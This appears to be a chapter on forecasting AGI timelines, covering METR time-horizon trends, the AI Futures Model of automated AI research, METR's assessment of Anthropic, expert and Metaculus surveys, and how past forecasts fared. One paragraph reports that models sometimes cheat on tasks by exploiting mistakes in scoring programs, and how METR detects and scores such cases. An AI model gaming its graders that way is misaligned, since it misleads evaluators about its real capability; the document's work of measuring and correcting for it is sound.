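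*METR Time Horizons* derived a median of three years to AGI from the faster trend. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR staff member expected AI research to be automated by the end of 2028, and AI to beat people at more than 95% of today's intellectual work a year later. They also warned that limits on computing power might slow progress around 2030. In the table above, the fast rates reach a year-long horizon before 2030 and the seven-month rate reaches it around 2030, so a slowdown then would mainly affect forecasts that already assume slow growth or set a distant target.

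### Faster than exponential growth

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but there are reasons to expect later ones to be quicker. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. And if AI ever matches people on projects of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit, which is impossible if the doubling time stays constant.

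Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for n doublings is then

wait = 3.6 months × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

AI reaches a one-year horizon after 16 months instead of 20, and a hundred-year horizon after 26 months instead of 44. The total time approaches 36 months as the number of doublings grows but never exceeds it, so AI would reach any horizon within three years, and the choice of target matters much less. If the first doubling takes seven months, the limit is just under six years.

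METR reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Doubling times have shortened since then, but a single speed-up when reasoning models arrived would explain that about as well as continuous acceleration.

*AI 2027* used a faster-than-exponential curve, and its early part was too steep. A reader replying to tdo pointed out that, on that curve, the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. In January 2026 the longest *50%* horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and 80% horizons are several times shorter. Forecasters can still believe in acceleration, but their figure for how much faster each doubling comes than the last is close to a guess, and it has a large effect on the date.

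### How far to trust the horizons

Since May 2026 METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR can only estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and the best models failed few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the set "nearly saturated". The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Longer tasks raise the limit on what METR can measure, but paying professionals to spend weeks on each one is expensive, and the times for the much longer tasks in the November update are also estimates. The 40-hour starting point in the calculations above is therefore uncertain.

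*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them all 2.3 times too long or too short. METR discards failed human attempts, which made up about half of the attempts on tasks longer than a minute in the original study. Accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%.

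These errors have a modest effect on dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. One possible bias could be more serious because it would change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

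The people METR times are new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a few real repairs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and AI performance fitted the contractors' times. Horizons measured against experienced staff would therefore be 5 to 18 times shorter. A forecaster asking when AI could replace such staff would need to add between two and four doublings, or 8 to 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

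METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained, the instructions are complete, and a program can check the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about equally fast on both. This suggests that messiness delays AI by a fixed amount of time, though even the messiest of these tasks is scored automatically. The pattern may be different for tasks taken from actual work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that horizons on such tasks are far shorter and growing more slowly.

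Models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for cheating, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. If a model passes all six attempts at a task but cheated in two, its success rate is 100% if METR counts those two as successes and 67% if it counts them as failures. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can noticeably change a leading model's time horizon.

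Finally, AI's horizon in software differs from its horizon in other cognitive work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AGI must be able to do nearly all of that work, so its date depends on the fields where AI is weakest. If a field is a thousand times behind software and improves at the same rate, it needs ten more doublings to reach software's current level. That takes three years at the current pace and almost six at the older one, a longer delay than any other correction in this section adds.

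## Forecasting from the automation of AI research

Forecasts based on computing power or task length usually extend a trend without modeling the research behind it. AI now does part of that research, since much of the work of improving a model is programming, which AI does well. If AI makes researchers faster, better models arrive sooner and make the researchers faster still. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). It is the main argument for short timelines, because AI only has to be good at AI research for the loop to start, and that can happen long before AGI exists.

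Using AI to speed up AI research does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Every advance uses up an easy idea, so the next one usually takes more work. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months, and each advance makes research 50% faster but leaves the next one needing 20% more work. The second advance then takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. Under these assumptions, infinitely many advances would fit into five years. If each advance instead needs 60% more work than the last, the second takes 12.8 months, and progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how fast AI's contribution grows and how fast ideas get harder to find.

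### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project simulates this loop with a program called the AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025 and revised several times since. Its inputs are projections of the leading company's computing power and human staff. Some of the computing power trains new models, and some runs experiments that test which ideas work.

The program combines the work of human engineers and AI agents into a single quantity of coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The result is the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

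More coding labour lets a company run more experiments, within the limits of its computing power. How much it learns from them depends on what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement to choose promising experiments and interpret the results. AI's taste also improves with effective compute. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, Lifland estimates that a top researcher's taste gives about a fourfold advantage over a median researcher's. AI with the taste of the best people could therefore learn much more from the same computing power.

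The experiments lead to better algorithms, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and growth in training compute together raise effective compute, and the cycle starts again with a more capable AI. In August the authors added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. This made the fastest take-offs less likely.

The simulation passes the Automated Coder milestone, then the Superhuman AI Researcher, TED-AI and superintelligence. It reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The dates at which the runs reach a milestone form the forecast for it.

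### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Nobody can measure in advance how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so the forecasters take a quantity they can observe today, guess its value at the milestone, and extend the trend to that value.

These forecasts began with METR's time horizon, but the target horizon and the assumed acceleration are both close to guesses. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

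Company revenue is easier to measure. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and in August the forecasters put the ECI's growth at 15 points a year. At that pace, if an Automated Coder corresponded to a hypothetical hundredfold increase in revenue, it would be two years away. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Growth also differs between companies, and Todd put it at three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic.

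The authors now give the most weight to coding uplift. A company would rather lose its engineers than an Automated Coder, which implies that the AI multiplies engineers' output many times. The required uplift is therefore less of a guess than the required time horizon. The authors also expect uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons, but it is hard to measure.

Without AI, uplift is 1. The simple version of the method therefore tracks the excess, uplift − 1, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

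wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. At that rate, the uplift would reach the target in May 2028.

His present uplift of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour. A METR experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The table shows the wait in months for a target of 20.

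| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Present uplift 1.2 | Present uplift 2 | Present uplift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 months | 33 | 21 | 13 |
| 10 months | 66 | 42 | 27 |

If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2029, a year later than in Kokotajlo's case. If uplift was 2 but its excess over 1 takes ten months to double, the date is early 2030. The date depends less on the target uplift. Replacing 20 with 32, the uplift at the milestone in the full model's median case, adds less than four months.

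The evidence for the doubling time comes mostly from surveys of staff at one company, Anthropic. Their reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because the Mythos model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who suspected that uplift was growing more slowly.

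Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the same person chose the parameters for all three forecasts. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

### How the dates have moved since *AI 2027*

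When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the model behind it forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. At the end of 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which assumed a smaller speedup from partly automated research. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

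By April 2026 these medians had moved earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Coding agents had also become a large business, with Anthropic's Claude Code earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The August update changed the dates only slightly. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the group for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

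The group also compares actual progress with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each measurable prediction. For example, something that takes 16 months instead of the predicted 12 has a pace of 75%. When the predictions for 2025 were grouped by category, the pace was around 65%. Across individual predictions, the average was 75% and the median 84%. In August, with more data, the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

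That is close for a month-by-month story, but the authors graded their own scenario and made some choices in doing so. They dropped older benchmark and computing-power predictions from the August count. They also decided that AI had been helping researchers less at the start of the story than they had thought, which lowered the pace for uplift. The scenario got some of the politics wrong. In it, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. The most dramatic claims are about 2027, so they can't be tested yet.

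### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, added to the little evidence outsiders had of how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw figures on training compute, staffing and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

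METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure falls when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025.

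The estimate is close to Anthropic's private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

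Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

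Anthropic also had a financial incentive to report rapid progress, which might appeal to investors. It was about to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's public statement had been more cautious than METR's finding, which makes it less likely that the company was promoting an exaggerated figure. A larger weakness is that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard tasks.

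### The November forecasts

The assessment surprised the AI Futures Project. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold figure, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though progress on the scenario's other measures is mostly behind schedule.

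All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group tried several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
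| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least trust. To get it, the forecasters discarded all but the few extreme simulated runs that matched METR's result. If the model was that wrong about November 2026, the remaining runs may also be wrong about the following months. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well moves the date later. The forecasters could not determine why their model had failed, and they call their analysis highly preliminary.

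Most of the simpler methods give dates in the second half of 2027, but they draw on overlapping evidence from one company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates are too early.

### Whether researchers are really that much faster

Self-reported productivity gains from AI may be inflated. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI wrote much of the code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos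 actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt said he thought a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff was very unlikely, and that believing it would radically shorten his timelines.

A constant exaggeration has a limited effect on the forecast. If the true excess is always a third of what people report, the doubling time stays the same and the wait grows by 1.6 doublings, or eight months at five months per doubling. An exaggeration that grows over time has a larger effect because it also changes the doubling time. Suppose uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 2 rather than to 4. The excess then doubled twice rather than 3.6 times, and the adjusted doubling time is 6.3 months rather than 3.5. The wait for an Automated Coder becomes 27 months, compared with nine if the survey is right.

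METR's assessment offers a partial check on the surveys, because researchers must be much more than twice as fast for progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the speedup that a doubling would require. Training compute keeps growing at its own rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the acceleration. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues estimated. For effective compute to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithms then have to improve 2.9 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty.

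Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so research that is two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

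The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, the same calculation gives a labour uplift of about 2.5 if Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 23 if it is three times as fast. METR's range is therefore compatible with staff exaggerating a great deal or not at all. But even the low end is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 1.2, unless something other than AI caused the acceleration.

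A controlled experiment would be better evidence, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries one. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compares two models, it cannot show how much faster either is than working without AI. It also covers a single task with an easily measured result, which is the sort of work AI does best.

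### The limit set by experiments

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples labour and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand the two together, since each makes the other more valuable. If it did, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but research compute, which is used for experiments, is a separate input.

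This objection implies that future acceleration would require more resources. Under the formula, a twentyfold labour uplift with no extra research compute speeds up software progress only 5.2 times. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 3.2 times as fast as before, until ideas became harder to find. At that rate, a decade of progress would take about three years.

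AI might loosen this limit by improving research taste, because a company that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the overall conclusion unsurprising but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

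### The hardest tasks

Automation could also stall at the tasks AI finds hardest. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of engineers' work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Then:

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

An uplift of 2 requires AI to take over half of the work, an uplift of 10 requires 90%, and Kokotajlo's target of 20 requires 95%. If AI stalls at 90%, uplift never passes 10, but the exponential formula would still produce a date for the Automated Coder. Companies can partly overcome this limit by reorganising their work to avoid the tasks AI does badly.

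The AI Futures Model has no permanent ceiling of this kind. Its curve for the automated share of coding tasks levels off above 100%, so AI eventually reaches every task. Its developers consider it unrealistic that people would always be better than AI at some important part of coding. That is reasonable in the long run, but it leaves open how long the last 5% will take. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

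Halstead thinks the trend could also slow if the bottleneck for an Automated Coder turns out to be what he calls "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI judges correctly what is true and does what its users intend. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill cannot make up for the weakness, uplift will grow more slowly too. People would then spend much of their remaining time checking the AI's work, even if it wrote code very well.

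## What surveys and forecasters predict, and how past predictions did

Forecasters who model the automation of AI research expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 or soon after. Larger groups, whose members give dates without building a model, mostly expect AGI later, some by decades. A pooled forecast combines a group's answers, often by taking the median, so that one person's mistakes offset another's. But the mistakes don't cancel if most people err in the same direction, so it matters how earlier forecasts turned out.

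### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues have surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability for each of their two questions about human-level AI.

| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
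| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for tasks barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after ChatGPT appeared.

The two columns are at least 69 years apart in every survey, so the gap is not an accident of the 2023 sample. That year, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the question about occupations. The organisers divided respondents at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The most likely cause of the gap is therefore the questions themselves, in particular that only the occupation group had to consider hard-to-automate jobs first.

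The way the forecasts were calculated may widen the gap further. Half the respondents gave their probability that AI would reach the milestone within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Someone who gives a 30% chance within 50 years has not said when the chance reaches 50%, so the fitted curve supplies that date. The 2116 forecast was 93 years away, well beyond the last year most of these people had considered. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

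The other half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. This change alone halved the predicted wait for AI that can do every task, from 34 years to 17. Wording can have much larger effects when the event is unfamiliar. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) describes a 2023 survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison.

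Even specialists can misstate what a survey asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations as a framing effect. But it describes the tasks question as asking when AI will carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far lower bar than the actual wording, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

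In a third set of answers, the researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If each area continues at the same speed, the median one will reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year wait for all tasks than to the 93-year wait for all occupations, which suggests that the earlier date better reflects what the researchers believe about the technology.

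### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The superforecasters qualified by making unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

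In the eighth survey, from April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both groups gave a one-in-five chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100. Accounting for that chance lowers the experts' figures to roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict their own agreement, which may come years after a system meets the definition. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the form of an earlier LEAP question, which made it hard to tell what the panelists expected. The median also hides wide disagreement. The Millennium Prize problems are a handful of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one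 of them by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it at any time. Its best-known AGI question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In July 2026 the median answer was November 2030. For a weaker version of general AI, the median was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

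These forecasts change with events. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI in April 2030. By that October, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, they expected it in October 2033. Coding agents then improved sharply, and by July 2026 the date was back in 2030. The date for the weaker system moved by less than three weeks between October 2025 and July 2026, so forecasters had mainly changed their minds about how quickly the stronger system would follow it.

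The criteria are broader than AGI in one way and easier in others. Longterm Wiki lists a Turing test (judges try to tell the machine from a person in conversation), robotic skills, and high scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and APPS (a set of programming problems). Robotics goes beyond cognitive work, so including it could delay the date. The other criteria are easier than doing nearly everyone's desk job, and a system could satisfy all of them and still be unable to replace a worker.

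| Forecast | Made in | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 |
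| Metaculus | July 2026 | First weakly general AI | September 2027 |

### Why the panels expect AGI later than the modellers do

Definitions account for some of the difference. The conference authors estimated when machines that can also do physical work would arrive, and LEAP's AGI must be able to do every desk job at a limited cost. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it soon after AI that can automate research. That standard is at least as high as LEAP's, so most of the disagreement must be about the speed of progress.

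LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizon differ in how far they extend current trends. At the start of the survey, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If that means the middle of the year, each doubling after 2026 would take nearly three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies about 15 months per doubling. The experts either expected a severe slowdown almost at once or answered the two questions without comparing them. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since such experts are busy. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the experts had expected by December had already happened.

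The panels also give less weight to AI speeding up its own development. The median conference author gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median author gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions in that time. The AI Futures Project assumes in its models that much of the speed-up comes earlier, while AI is still catching up with people.

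It is hard to say whose knowledge is more relevant. Conference authors know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, may lack general forecasting skill, while superforecasters have that skill but usually know less about AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that were asked in a 2022 tournament and had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

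Selection has the opposite effect, skewing forecasts early, because someone who expects AGI within a few years has more reason to model it or follow a Metaculus question than someone who expects it in 2080. This affects the conference surveys less, because most groups of authors replied at similar rates. The surveys' dates still depend on the mix of respondents, since people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

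### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what happened. He scored his own predictions, including some he made as a member of LEAP, alongside those of other groups. The benchmarks included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

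| Item | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
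| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. His own benchmark forecasts were higher than most but still far too low. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, it generally took six to eighteen months.

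These misses are easier to judge in time than in percentage points. Revenue and the METR horizon reached the forecast level five to eight months early, in forecasts made about a year ahead. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach the high nineties in 2030 and was off by more than three years. The mathematics forecast, from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 conference authors, missed by about 28 years. Todd did little better on that question, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The longest-range forecast had the largest error, which is a reason to discount dates such as 2047 and 2050, but a single miss in mathematics isn't enough to tell by how much.

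Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Near the bottom of a benchmark's S-shaped curve, a constant gain in capability multiplies the score. If one gain takes a model from 2% to 4%, the next two gains of the same size will take it to roughly 8% and then about 16%, but someone who adds two points each time would expect only 8% after both.

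Forecasters who followed the field closely did better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined another survey. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large error was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where models beat the forecast by 20 points. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the respondents underestimated revenue growth, overestimated how much the public would care about AI, and already had fairly short timelines. Their accuracy is evidence for the trends they extended, but one year of good benchmark forecasts is weak evidence for their AGI dates.

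In March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6's strong result, Cotra raised her year-end forecast for METR's 50% horizon from 24 hours to more than 100. She may have overcorrected, since the best figure reported in November was about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to a harder mix of tasks by then, but it suggests that forecasters can overreact when they have just underestimated AI.

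### When the optimists were wrong

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code that year, and Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years.

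Only one of the five predictions came true, but five is a tiny sample, and the site picks out the most attention-grabbing claims. Musk's prediction was simply wrong, but at least one of the other misses was fairly narrow. Wiblin notes that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's own code by July 2026, so Amodei's prediction, though wrong for the world in 2025, was not far off for his own company a year later.

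Hinton's prediction was wrong in a different way. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. AI Forecast Ledger graded the prediction on whether demand for radiologists had fallen, although Hinton based it on how well software would read scans. Software can read scans well without replacing radiologists, because their job includes other tasks.

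### Which forecasts tested reliability or the replacement of workers

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmark scores and revenue, and neither measures whether AI is becoming dependable enough to work alone. A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so it can rise while failures stay just as hard to predict. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but they may still be checking everything it produces.

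METR's 80% horizon comes closer to measuring reliability, because it sets a stricter standard than an even chance of success. It also exceeded forecasts, which is evidence against the view that progress at that standard would stall. But a model at its 80% horizon still fails one attempt in five, and the figure does not show whether it fails on the same tasks each time. Cotra reports that of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

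The items about work provide little evidence about AI replacing people. The 5.7% figure counts tasks in which AI *helped*, so a person was still involved. Forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment, but this could be because AI was too unreliable to replace people, because companies were slow to adopt it, or because it lacked some necessary skill. Their success therefore doesn't favour the reliability argument over other explanations.

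Between 2016 and 2023, despite rapid progress in AI, researchers in the conference surveys moved their predicted dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later. All three jobs involve some physical work. Their predicted date for automating AI researchers moved earlier. These are changes of opinion, so they can't show who will be right.

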